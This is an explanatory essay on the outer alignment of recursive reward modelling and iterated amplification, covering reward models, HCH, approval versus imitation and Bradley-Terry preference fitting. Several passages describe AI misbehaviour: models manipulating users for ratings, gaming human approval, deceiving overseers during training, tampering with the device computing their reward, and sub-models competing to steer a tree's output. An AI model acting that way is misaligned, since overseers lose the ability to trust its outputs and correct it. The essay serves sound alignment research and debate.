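# Outer alignment of recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification

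## How do these schemes turn human judgement into a training objective?

Recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification are two proposed methods for training AI systems on work that people cannot judge well unaided. In both, a person judges work or answers questions with help from previously trained AI systems, and the result becomes the training signal for the next system. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI published the proposals in 2018. Both are now considered forms of "scalable" or "amplified" oversight, which attempts to use AI to extend human judgement. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists them among the proposed mechanisms, alongside AI critics and debate. Whether such an objective matches what people want is an open question, and the answer may differ between perfect training and training in practice.

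### Work that nobody can judge unaided

Training needs a signal of how well the system is doing. A program can supply it for a game of Go, and a person can supply it by labelling an image. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call a third group of tasks "beyond human scale". These include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. No one can do such a task alone, or take in enough of what the system observes to judge whether it is acting well. Learning from the eventual results would be slow, because a developer would wait about ten years for each new data point on, for example, the long-term health of public transit systems. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, add cases that are too technical for most users, such as machine code, or whose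 effects come late, such as a new gene in an ecosystem.

When an objective is hard to measure, the usual approach is to measure something easier instead. User satisfaction, for example, is a reasonable proxy for long-term benefit to society as long as it isn't optimised too strongly. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system which maximises reported satisfaction may learn to maintain false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

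Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an example of AI-assisted judgement. An AI system drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. A second system, trained to find flaws, points out a few suspect lines, and a person can quickly decide whether they defeat the purpose of the contract. The person still makes the decision but doesn't read the lines that the second system never points out, so the quality of the judgement depends on the quality of that system.

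### Reward models, and two ways for training to go wrong

A *reward model* learns from human judgements to score an AI system's outputs or behaviour. In *reward modelling*, the user gives feedback, for instance by choosing the better of two attempts, and the reward model learns to predict that feedback. An agent learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to get high scores from the reward model. In Leike and colleagues' version, both kinds of learning happen at the same time, so the user keeps seeing what the agent does and can correct the reward model. Chatbot developers know reward modelling as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

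With a reward model, the user does not have to rate everything the agent does, which would take far too long. The user also does not need to know how to do the task, or which of a thousand earlier steps made the result good. Reward modelling leaves the agent to solve this *credit assignment problem* of working out which steps mattered.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, separates two questions about training. *Outer alignment* concerns whether we would like a model that was trying to do well on the training objective. *Inner alignment* concerns whether training produces a model that is trying to do so. Either can fail without the other. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that reward models have a documented bias towards longer answers. An agent that pads its answers for such a reward model is doing what its objective rewards,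 so the fault is in the outer alignment. If the reward model penalised padding but training produced an agent with some other aim, the fault would be in the inner alignment.

Hubinger also uses a stricter definition of outer alignment that considers only models with the lowest possible loss, the measure of error that training reduces. An objective is *outer aligned at optimum* if every such model is at least trying to do what we want, even if it makes honest mistakes.

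### Recursive reward modelling, with a fantasy novel

Step 1 of recursive reward modelling is plain reward modelling, in which the user trains an agent, A1, on the user's own unassisted feedback. In step 2 the user trains a second agent, A2, and consults A1 while judging what A2 does. In general, agent A(k−1) helps the user judge agent A(k). The helping agent may, for example, look up background, summarise a large amount of material, interpret the internal workings of the agent under evaluation, or solve a subproblem the user gives it.

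Leike and colleagues' running example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Giving feedback on novels takes a long time, because the user would have to read each one to the end and judge it. So the user gets an assistant, which summarises the plot, checks spelling and grammar, summarises how the characters develop, and assesses the flow of the prose. The user uses these reports to judge the book. That judgement trains the agent's reward model, and the agent learns to write books that the reward model scores highly.

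The user also trains the assistant by reward modelling. The user judges its plot summaries and its remarks on the prose, a reward model learns from those judgements, and the assistant learns to score well under that model. In the numbering above, the assistant is A1 and the novelist is A2. Most educated people could do the assistant's jobs. Leike and colleagues argue that each job is strictly simpler than writing a novel, because it concerns one aspect of the book and requires much less text.

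However, a task that is simpler to do can still be hard to check. A user can verify a spelling correction at a glance, but verifying a summary of a novel requires reading the novel, which is the work the assistant was meant to save. The user could train the summariser on texts short enough to read and trust it to cope with longer ones, or could give the summariser an assistant of its own. The second option makes the scheme recursive.

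The 2018 paper compares recursive reward modelling to a company in which each manager evaluates only their own reports, with help from other teams, and is evaluated by someone else. The user is involved at every level, teaching the employees their jobs and the managers how to evaluate. As levels are added, the user does a smaller share of the evaluating and leaves more of the detail to systems they have come to trust. The paper leaves open whether mistakes by the agent at one level, A(k−1), lead to larger mistakes by the agent at the next, A(k).

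### What the scheme takes for granted

The first of Leike and colleagues' two assumptions is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They reason that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning can already handle fuzzy concepts, such as what makes a picture a picture of a cat, given enough labelled examples. They also argue that a suitable reward function exists if any course of behaviour avoids the problems we worry about. This function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its behaviour so far belongs to the set of all such courses, which makes all optimal behaviour acceptable. The argument is correct but of limited use, because the difficulty, as they acknowledge, is learning such a function from a finite amount of feedback.

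The second assumption is that for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behaviour. "Easier" can mean that it takes less labour or fewer insights. The recursion depends on this assumption at every level, because otherwise the user and A(k−1) would have no advantage over A(k). Jan Leike makes the same point in a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where he says that a common theme of the different ideas for scalable oversight is to give people the easier job of evaluating and use AI assistance to make it easier still.

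The paper gives a counterexample to its own assumption that outcomes are easier to evaluate than to produce. If the outcome is only a yes or no, a person who wants to know whether "yes" is right may have to answer the question from scratch. The paper argues that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. That seems right for a mathematical proof. It is less clear for questions where a wrong explanation can be as convincing as a correct one, since the explanation then does little to help the user judge the answer.

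The evaluation has to be divided up so that every aspect of the outcome is covered, because the new agent may optimise a neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. Suppose that in the novel example no assistant checks whether the plot contradicts itself. An agent trained to produce fine sentences and vivid characters then has no reason to keep the plot consistent, and if an inconsistency makes a scene better, the training rewards it. Leike and colleagues hope to use the scheme on this problem too, with one agent proposing a way to divide up the evaluation and another criticising the proposal by naming what it leaves out. That may well help, but somebody then has to judge the critic. Seven years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still described the difficulty of recursive reward modelling as deciding which simpler subproblems to train the helpers on.

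*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) considers a single agent and a single user, setting aside whose preferences the agent should follow and how to weigh one user against another. Wei Dai argued in a comment on Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), the forum post that announced the paper, that even this narrower problem may not be well defined. People judge sensibly within a narrow range of situations, and a very capable agent could change the user's surroundings until the user is far outside that range. It is then unclear whether an agent that keeps satisfying whatever the user happens to approve of is aligned with the user. Leike, the paper's first author, answered that the problem was obviously important but out of scope, and that aligning one agent with one user seemed the hardest technical part. Wei Dai was not persuaded that the two problems could be separated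 so neatly. "What people want" is therefore a less definite target for outer alignment than it appears in the reward modelling setup.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues train a model to answer questions. A person receives a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, and puts it to a copy of the current model. The person reads the reply and asks another subquestion, repeating this a fixed number of times before writing the final answer. The model learns to predict that answer directly from the original question.

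*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* illustrates this kind of reasoning by estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. A rough estimate can be worked out from how many people live there, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. A model trained on many such estimates learns to give the estimate directly.

At first the model answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone. The model learns the answers to questions that the person can handle without help. Its replies to simple subquestions are then useful, so the person can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, and the model learns those answers in turn. At each stage the person with the model's help does modestly better than the model alone, and the model is trained to match that improving performance. The help can be inefficient,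 since the model can still learn from ten copies of itself that together do only ten per cent better than one.

Few people would sit through the number of questions that this takes, so the 2018 implementation includes a second model that learns to play the person's part. Four processes run side by side:

1. The person answers some questions with the model's help, and the system records every subquestion and every final answer.
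2. The second model learns from these records to predict which subquestions the person asks and how the person combines the replies.
3. The second model takes the person's place and answers many more questions, again with the first model's help.
4. The first model learns from the resulting pairs of question and answer.

The second model only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take much less data than learning whole tasks. But the training answers then come from an imitation of the person, so errors in the imitation carry over into the objective. The developers must also keep updating the imitation, because the person's reactions depend on the first model's replies, which change throughout training.

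This procedure has no external measure of a good answer. The objective is implicit in how the person coordinates the copies of the model. In the paper's longest example, the question is which of two designs for a transit system is better. The person asks for comparisons of their usefulness and cost, and for a search for risks. Cost then splits into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city and so on, down to details such as the interest rate on debt. Somebody has to decide how much a saving today counts against an expense in twenty years, or which risks are acceptable, and these are value judgements. The paper expresses the hope that the model will learn the values along with the competence.

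Iterated amplification works only if a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues point to human organisations, which often outperform individuals despite office politics that copies of a model would not have. The training questions must also be broad enough to include the subquestions people will ask. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) say both schemes also assume that a single person can give a clear and correct judgement on each subtask. They doubt this for AI safety research. For example, experts can disagree about how relevant an experiment on one model is to the safety of its successor, however finely the rest of the work is divided. They say dividing the work is still useful as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but how far that holds is unknown.

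### One amplification step, three training signals

In the discussion below Vika's post, Paul Christiano described iterated amplification as a general framework with two pieces. *Amplification* makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task into parts and calling the agent on each one. *Distillation* uses the resulting strong but slow expert to train a fast agent. The output of each piece is the input of the other. Christiano found the split useful for analysis, but expected one of the two pieces to contain almost all of the difficulty.

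Hubinger writes the amplification step as Amp(M), meaning a human who answers a question with access to a model M (an *assisted evaluator*). Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for a human H with several copies of a model X. The variants differ in what M learns from Amp(M).

In imitative amplification, M learns to give the answer that Amp(M), a person assisted by copies of M, would give. The error is the distance between the two answers, which a program can compute. The person and the copies must produce their answer first, so M can only learn what they can work out together.

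In approval-based amplification, the model M gives an answer, Amp(M) (a human assisted by M) rates it, and M learns to maximise that rating. This can reward good ideas that no human would have come up with, provided that the human recognises them, but it can also reward bad ideas that sound convincing. Because each rating covers a single answer, it gives M no incentive to plan beyond that answer.

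In *reward modelling*, Amp(M) gives feedback on behaviour, a reward model learns from the feedback, and M learns to maximise the reward model's score, possibly over a long series of actions. M can therefore find plans whose early steps look pointless but help later. If M were instead trained on approval of single actions, the user would have to see the point of each step in advance and would also be responsible for spotting long-term harm.

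With the first signal, the person and the helpers write the novel and the model copies it. With the second, the model could offer one page at a time, and the assisted person would say how good each page is. With the third, the model writes the whole book and has to work out which choice in chapter two made the ending work. Hubinger treats recursive reward modelling as amplification with this third signal, provided that A1, A2 and the rest are one model at successive times. The 2018 paper starts with separate agents, though it allows them to share parameters. The choice of signal matters for outer alignment because it changes what the scheme converges to under perfect training.

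### Where the two schemes differ

The schemes differ in another way besides this last step, though descriptions of them can make it easy to miss. Leike and colleagues call their proposal an instance of iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation, and Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications one would learn a reward function from the assisted human and train the model on that.

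In recursive reward modelling, an agent tries to achieve the objective, and a second agent helps the human evaluate the attempt. Leike explained this to a forum reader who had asked how the scheme would deal with the sum 1+2+3+4. The reader presumed that one agent would split it into 1+2 and 3+4 and that others would work out the parts. Leike replied that this was a different scheme, the imitation of expert reasoning, and that in recursive reward modelling "decomposition only happens on the evaluation". In Leike's example, an agent proposes a plan and an assistant names its largest weakness. The human decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, and judges the plan accordingly.

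In iterated amplification as Christiano and colleagues propose it, the person breaks up the task, whereas in recursive reward modelling the person breaks up the evaluation. An agent trained by recursive reward modelling to write a novel can write the chapters in any order and by any method, and the user does not need a view on how to write one. This is much of the method's appeal, since few users could break novel-writing into steps that a model could follow. However, the user's judgement influences the novel only through the evaluation. Users can give feedback on how the agent arrived at its result, but *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* acknowledges that this may be difficult if the agent's internal workings are hard to interpret.

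According to the same paper, systems that imitate expert reasoning should be easier to interpret and trust, though they may perform somewhat worse. This advantage is smaller if the fast model learns only the final answers. Christiano and colleagues discard the decomposition after using it to generate training data, and they say that the trained model may solve the task in a totally different way. The person's reasoning then determines only which answers count as correct.

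## What does each scheme converge to if training is perfect?

Perfect training means unlimited data, a model large enough to represent any behaviour, and as much computing time as needed. No developer will ever have these, but assuming them isolates the objective, because better training could not fix any bad result that remains.

### An optimum that nobody reaches

Hubinger calls a loss function L "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that minimizes L, out of all functions from inputs to outputs, is trying to do what we want. Because the model only has to try, imitative amplification can qualify even though its optimum is a group of fallible people. A more obvious definition would require L = −aU + b, where U measures what we care about, a is a positive constant and b is any constant. Hubinger thinks such a loss function would be nearly impossible to find.

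An optimum that is out of reach still matters because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it. A loss function may work well with today's models and fail when stronger models push the loss lower. The measure and the goal may be correlated without one causing the other (causal Goodhart), or the link may hold in ordinary cases and break in extreme ones (extremal). The highest score also tends to be one inflated by chance error (regressional), and another agent may exploit the measure for its own ends (adversarial). Hubinger argues that alignment at optimum almost entirely rules out the causal and extremal kinds, because the link then holds at the extreme. The regressional and adversarial kinds disappear in the limit but can do damage before training reaches it, for instance if a model deceives its overseers during training.

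This protection is incomplete because the definition covers only functions that reach l* exactly. A function whose loss is slightly above l* may still do something terrible on a rare input.

Readers found other problems with the definition. One argued that any optimal model can be modified to break into the operating system before it does anything else. The modified program maps the same inputs to the same outputs, so it has the same loss, and therefore no loss function that depends only on outputs can be outer aligned at optimum. Hubinger's answer is to count every channel between the program and the world as an input or output, so that the break-in makes the modified program a different function. This handles the break-in, but it works less well for the objection's other example, a program that mistreats simulated minds while it computes its answer, because that harm may never affect anything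 outside the program.

Christiano has argued that an ideal predictor, which weights all possible programs by their simplicity (the "universal prior"), might give weight to programs that contain deceptive optimisers. On this basis, Hubinger judges that "microscope AI", a plan to train a pure predictor and study what it has learned, is probably not outer aligned. But imitation is a kind of prediction too, so the same worry should apply to imitative amplification. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* argues that the universal prior is an inner alignment problem instead. That seems right given Hubinger's reading of "optimal", which requires the model to give the lowest-loss output on every input it ever receives, including after deployment. A predictor that waits for an important moment to predict wrongly is not optimal in this sense.

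### Turner's case against the question

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner (2022) rejects the plan behind the definition, which is to capture what we want in a loss function and train a system that cares only about that loss. Turner objects that such a system cares about evaluations rather than the thing evaluated. A clever system will search for whatever the evaluator wrongly scores highly, so the developers must build an evaluator that can withstand an opponent smarter than they are. Turner suspects that this is unnecessary and harder than the whole of alignment.

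Turner argues that a loss function shapes a model as a chisel shapes a statue, so it doesn't have to resemble the result, just as a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, without caring about lifted paws. Turner adds that human values did not arise from people learning to maximise their brains' reward signals. For example, a soldier who dies to protect friends is plainly not maximising reward. Turner sees little point in debating signals as elaborate as recursive reward modelling while researchers still can't settle how a system would turn out if it were rewarded for making someone smile.

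Hubinger has conceded part of this, and later took the view that the biggest mistake in the inner/outer vocabulary was to assume that developers would first choose a good loss function and then train a model to pursue it. Others keep a two-step plan but restate it. Developers first look for a scoring function under which optimal and *nearly* optimal behaviour is desirable, and then for behaviour that is nearly optimal under it. If both steps succeed, the outcome is good, whatever goes on inside the model. Including nearly optimal behaviour also closes the gap in Hubinger's definition. Another response accepts the chisel metaphor but draws the opposite conclusion from it, that developers have less control than they thought if the loss does not determine the system's eventual goals.

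Turner's argument does not change what each scheme converges to under perfect training, but it makes that limit weaker evidence about how good the actual system will be. This applies equally to good and bad limits.

Turner points out that any objective has to run on a physical device, and that an agent with enough power over the world can get a higher score by altering the device than by doing the task. Hubinger agrees that the ways of hacking a loss are part of its specification, so this would count as a failure of outer alignment. Tampering threatens recursive reward modelling more than imitation, because a score can always go higher, whereas imitation error can't fall below zero, which an honest copy already reaches. Tampering can therefore only tie with honest imitation, but a tie still matters because the definition requires *every* optimal model to be aligned.

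### One question, three trees

The limit of imitative amplification is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016), Paul Christiano imagines a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano thought HCH had plenty of problems, but he knew of no better way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment".

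With imitation, the loss is zero when M(x), the model's answer to question x, always equals Amp(M)(x), so M = Amp(M). Substituting Amp(M) for the M on the right gives M = Amp(Amp(M)), and doing so again gives M = Amp(Amp(Amp(M))). Each substitution replaces the model with another layer of people. If every line of questions eventually ends, repeating the substitution leaves only people to answer them.

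With approval the substitution fails. M no longer equals the assisted person. It gives the answer that the assisted person rates highest:

M(x) = the answer a that maximises the approval of Amp(M′) for a,

where M′ is the model from the previous round. Replacing M′ by its own definition brings in another maximisation, over the approval of a person assisted by the still older M″. However far one goes, the models stay in. For recursive reward modelling, M is what comes out when the full process of reward modelling runs to perfection on the feedback of Amp(M′), and unrolling M′ brings in a second such process.

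Suppose the question is again which of two designs for a transit system a city should choose. Three levels look like this:

| Level | Imitative amplification | Approval-based amplification | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A person writes the answer, after asking what each design would cost. | M writes the answer that a person assisted by M′ would approve of most. | M does whatever earns the most reward from a reward model that learned from a person assisted by M′. |
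| Second | A copy of that person estimates the cost, after asking what interest the city would pay. | The person judging M asks M′ about the cost. M′ gives the answer that a person assisted by M″ would approve of most. | The person judging M has M′ check the cost. M′ does whatever earns the most reward from a reward model that learned from a person assisted by M″. |
| Third | Another copy estimates the interest rate. | The person judging M′ asks M″ about the interest rate. M″ seeks the approval of a person with a still older assistant. | The person judging M′ has M″ check the interest rate. M″ seeks reward from a reward model that learned from a person with a still older assistant. |

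In the second and third columns, each model is trained for the approval of the person *below* it. Hubinger places the newest model at the top and the oldest at the bottom, and describes the models as maximising the approval of their "descendants". The direction is easy to get backwards because the person who reads the cost estimate sits above M′. The person who judged M′ in training had the same role as this reader but an older assistant. If that judge accepted flattering or overconfident cost estimates, M′ now gives such estimates to the reader as help.

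Approval-based amplification converges to a tree with an approval-seeking model at every level, each seeking approval from a different subtree. Its output is not simply the answer that HCH would approve of most, because HCH contains no approval-seeking models. Hubinger considers it extremely likely that models can game human approval, given how much people already do this to one another, and thinks it would be hard to guarantee that the approval tree is outer aligned.

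Approval becomes imitation again if the person writes an answer before seeing the model's, then rates only how close the two are. A copy of the person's answer then gets the highest rating, so the limit is again HCH. Hubinger mentions this possibility but doubts that it escapes the gaming problem, because the person still reads the model's answer before rating, which can change what they take "close" to mean.

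Hubinger expresses the limit of recursive reward modelling in terms of the limits of many single reward-modelling steps, one at every model in the tree. Nobody knows exactly what a single step converges to, and these limits "could potentially involve deceptive or otherwise malign optimization". Hubinger therefore calls whether the tree is aligned "a very open question", which is a weaker claim than saying it is misaligned. The verdict on HCH differs because there the parts, at least, are known.

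Reward modelling adds a danger because it makes longer-horizon objectives harder to rule out. A model is *myopic* if it optimises only the reward for the current step or episode. In the approval tree, a model that seeks only its own rating gains nothing by steering the final decision. But if models trained by reward modelling have different objectives for the whole tree's final output, they may "jockey for control of the tree". M″, asked for an interest rate, might overstate it because a high rate favours the design it prefers, while M′ might bias its own estimate towards the other design. Hubinger notes that this would make the tree less useful as well as less aligned.

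### Is a tree of people safe?

The case for imitation so far, that its limit contains only people, depends on the tree being well defined, and it may not be. If Hugh answers every question by passing it unchanged to the machine and repeating the reply, then every machine satisfies M = Amp(M) and has zero loss. A commenter on Christiano's post gave a more sinister example, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. A machine that always returned it would also perfectly imitate Hugh consulting the machine. Christiano accepted that HCH is unique only if every chain of subquestions ends, and that somebody has to rule out the bad solutions. One remedy is for Hugh to answer directly whatever he can, split only the questions he can't, and keep track of how finely he has split them.

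Hubinger observes that a model which looks beyond the current answer might also lower its error by giving simpler, less useful replies, which would make the people who consult it easier to predict. Imitation therefore needs some condition on how M reaches zero loss, and Hubinger suggests myopia.

Suppose the instructions are good enough to single out one tree. Hubinger argues that this tree would be safe because developers can control what the people in it do. In particular, they can forbid anyone to help carry out an arbitrary computer program by hand, one small step per person. With that control, all the optimisation should come from the people and not, say, from ideas selected for how well they spread. A sceptic replied that human society is also just a bunch of humans and often does things no intelligent individual would decide on.

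Another objection was that alignment of this kind is too easy to achieve. If everyone in the tree is told to refuse any question beyond simple arithmetic, HCH is perfectly safe but useless. Hubinger agreed and restated the claim: an HCH made of actual people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. The safety claim then depends on what such a tree can do, and estimates of that vary widely. Christiano was asked about a tree with ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten questions to pass down. He guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass on references to material they had not read. Such a tree uses about 1.1 billion person-days of work, or three million years. The questioner was unconvinced, because nobody in the tree could become fluent in calculus in one day.

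Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, pressed this point in an exchange with Christiano in 2018. His example was Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that no everyday metaphor explains. Suppose each person in the tree can learn algebra in a day but not much more. He argued that either the tree never produces the method, or it does so without anyone in it understanding what they are doing. In the second case, the people's good intentions cannot guide the work. Yudkowsky compared the tree to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following rules for manipulating symbols. If the room can understand Chinese when the person inside does not, then the tree can likewise be unkind even if everyone in it is kind.

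Christiano replied that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, and that the argument had never been "aligned parts make an aligned whole". The scheme starts with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, then repeatedly combines them in ways that add ability without adding harmful optimisation. Christiano agreed that if the people end up running an optimiser they don't understand, the scheme is "back to square one". The two still disagreed on the empirical question of whether hard thinking can be broken into pieces that a person can understand, and Christiano proposed finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and testing them. The reply explains what HCH would need to be safe, but does not show that a tree able to do advanced mathematics would meet that need.

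Yudkowsky nevertheless thought exact imitation would have an advantage. It is usually easy to train for a property X but hard to train for X *and nothing else*. For instance, it is easier to check that a program solves Rubik's Cubes than to check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send a radio signal. An exact copy of a trustworthy person avoids this problem, because its outputs have only the properties that the person's would have. Yudkowsky's main objection was to the assumption that the copy would be exact. Imitating a Go master's style well enough to fool scholars takes more skill than beating the master, so a system able to imitate people exactly would already be very powerful and would need to be aligned by some other means. If the copy is only indistinguishable to a human judge, it could still cause harms that the judge cannot detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation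 was implausible and was not relying on it. He hoped instead for better oversight and more reliable training.

Much of this disagreement is therefore about imperfect training, and the two sides disagree less about what would happen if training were perfect. Hubinger thinks a real person, truly amplified with no copying errors, is very likely to be safe. Yudkowsky has said that even a faithfully simulated person would break if used in sufficiently strange and complicated ways, but that the schemes would fail long before that.

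### Inputs that corrupt the reader

William Saunders (2018) describes in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* how some inputs, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, may turn even a faithfully simulated, helpful person into a saboteur. An attacker could put such an input into the original question, or someone in the tree could come across one by chance. The corrupted person can then pass it to others through questions and answers. More copies mean more chances for this to start. If one consultation in ten million went wrong, Christiano's ten-level tree would contain about a hundred corrupted people.

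As a remedy, Christiano proposes letting each person see very little. A *low-bandwidth* overseer accepts only inputs from a fixed set, small enough for developers to check that nothing in it is corrupting. The person cannot look at larger pieces of material but can pass them to other copies. Saunders reports Christiano's guess that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ inputs allow phrases of two words, and 10³⁰ allow phrases of about seven.

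At this size, developers could record the person's response to every permitted input and replace the person with a lookup table. Saunders uses this as a test, reasoning that anyone who doubts that a great many lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. People rely on a lot of knowledge that they can apply to a whole sentence or picture but cannot spell out in pieces, and low-bandwidth overseers lose all of it. They would translate worse, for example, and might have to treat human translators as an outside source of information.

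Christiano thought the losses were acceptable after trying a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. One debater claims it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then defends the claim about the ears by describing lines and angles, until the dispute comes down to a single pixel that the judge may look at. The honest debater seemed to win easily. This suggests that amplification could classify images from tiny pieces, but three rounds are weak evidence, and the process looks nothing like how a person recognises a cat.

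The remedy also changes the scheme. The original attraction was that AI would learn to reason from people, but as Saunders describes it, people would now first work out how to reason explicitly, and AI would then learn that explicit method. Someone would have to write down in advance how to approach philosophical questions that an ordinary overseer might handle by good sense. Splitting questions can also go wrong. For example, dividing "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best by those values?" produces an action optimised for an approximate model of the user, and that model may be mistaken.

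It is also unclear how people who see only a few words at a time could do complex work without carrying out arbitrary programs step by step, which Hubinger's argument for safety would forbid. Hubinger doubts that this narrow version can do much, and prefers to let overseers see whole inputs and look for a way to filter out dangerous ones. The two defences of HCH therefore conflict, since Hubinger's relies on the whole inputs that the narrow version withholds and rules out the step-by-step programs that the narrow version seems to need.

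### Imitation or approval

The contrast between a tree of people and a tree with approval-seeking models in it may be less sharp than it looks. Saunders (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, points out that the people in HCH can themselves search for approval. Faced with question Y, a person could go through possible answers X, ask the helpers "How good is answer X to Y?" each time, and return the one with the best rating. A model that imitates this person perfectly returns the same answer as a model that learned by reinforcement to maximise the rating. With unlimited computation both converge to

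argmax over X of M2(X),

where M2(X) is the rating that the amplified overseer gives to X.

Wei Dai and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this was not imitation in the usual sense. If the overseer searches only a little, perhaps for safety, a faithful imitator should copy that limited search. Shah thought that both of Saunders's procedures were really reinforcement learning. Saunders answered that his point was about what imitation permits, since nothing in the imitation loss stops people from searching without limit. One can tell them to limit their search, but this requires defining a safe limited search, and the tree may then be unable to do the task.

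The critics are right about the definition, because the equation holds only for people who choose to run the search and so does not make the two schemes equivalent. But Saunders is also right about the risk, since the people in a "humans only" tree can still run that search. Wei Dai also asked what happens if M2 has flaws, since a long enough search will eventually find an answer that exploits them. Saunders agreed and said that this affects both versions. Saunders hoped that the overseer could spend more effort on each candidate as the search went on, or could reject many decent answers to avoid the bad ones, but did not demonstrate that either would work. Wei Dai suggested *quantilisation*, which means choosing at random among the better answers instead of insisting on the very best.

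Saunders later argued that developers should use imitation as much as possible on problems that can be split up so that people can solve them without search, because imitation is more likely to be safe there. But many problems may not split up this way. For instance, finding better ways to split up problems than people currently use is itself hard, and Saunders could not see how imitation would do it without a search for approval.

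Christiano had leaned towards approval from early on. The 2016 text includes an approval version, *max-HCH*, in which a learning algorithm maximises the evaluation of a person who can consult max-HCH. Neither max-HCH nor the version based on prediction can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH could probably match that algorithm's abilities and that the prediction version probably could not. In the 2019 discussion, he said he usually had reinforcement learning in mind as the method for training the fast model.

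The main reason is that the model will in practice be too small to copy its target, which is a person with many helpers. When imitation is only approximate, small errors can defeat the purpose of the behaviour. A robot that nearly reproduces the movements of someone picking up a glass may miss the glass. Training it on whether the glass is off the table would direct its limited capacity to what matters. Exact copying is also often harder than doing the task. A model that writes its answer piece by piece has to guess what the expert would write next at every point, which may be harder than finding some good answer.

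Christiano also thought that a developer who gave up reinforcement learning would fall behind others, unless it turned out to add nothing. He thought the main extra difficulty of approval, judging a model that knows more than its judge, would need solving anyway. Wei Dai suggested saving imitation by having the overseer simplify its answers to a level the model can learn, as a teacher does for a child.

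Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide reasoning among people, similarly switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them evaluate answers in pieces. It did this partly because evaluation is more convenient to study, since it needs smaller trees of people, and in reading comprehension experiments an expert who knows the whole text can stand in for the AI. Convenience is a good reason to choose an experiment, but it has no bearing on which limit is safer.

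Hubinger drew the opposite conclusion and argued for first testing whether imitation works, accepting a system that is slower by some constant factor if necessary. Hubinger also warned that approval-based training can look better than it is. Developers will notice that a persuasive idea is bad if it fails quickly when someone tries it, but if it takes years to fail, approval-based training will seem in the meantime to have produced the more capable system.

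Developers can also train a model on two signals at once, imitation of Amp(M) and Amp(M)'s success at a separate task. The limit is HCH if they phase out the task signal, and whatever behaviour does best at the task if they phase out imitation. They could also let the model do as well as it can at the task while staying within a fixed distance of HCH. Whether that is safe depends on how they measure the distance and on how much HCH can change before it stops being trustworthy. Yudkowsky guessed that with a plain numerical distance between outputs, and a clever adversary choosing the deviations, the safety guarantee would be gone "pretty damn fast".

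## What does a reward model learn from unlimited feedback?

The limiting tree of recursive reward modelling is built from many steps of reward modelling, so its alignment depends on what each step converges to. A single step is easier to study if the evaluator stays fixed, so suppose the same person or group, with the same assistants, judges outputs for as long as the developers like.

### Scores from comparisons

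Evaluators usually choose the better of two outputs instead of giving marks. Developers then fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If u(a) is the value of output a to the evaluator, the formula is

P(evaluator prefers a to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))).

Two outputs of equal value each win half the time. An output that is one point better wins 73% of the time, and one that is two points better wins 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the evaluator's actual choices as likely as possible.

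With unlimited comparisons of every pair, the developers know each of these probabilities exactly and can use them to calculate u(a) − u(b), which is the logarithm of the odds that a wins. An output that wins three comparisons out of four is ahead by log 3, or about 1.1 points. If the evaluator does choose by this formula, the reward model therefore recovers the evaluator's values, except for an added constant. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences in reward affect the choices, so adding 100 points to every score doesn't change them. An agent can choose between two transit plans without knowing the constant, but nobody can tell from the scores whether the better plan is good enough to build.

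The formula depends on the evaluator making mistakes at a particular rate, because the mistakes show how much better one output is than another. An evaluator who never makes mistakes always picks the better output, whether it is slightly better or much better.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* starts from behaviour to argue that there is a reward function for which all optimal behaviour is acceptable. It also claims that a model with enough capacity could learn the correct reward function given infinite data "from the right distribution", if necessary by storing every case in a lookup table.

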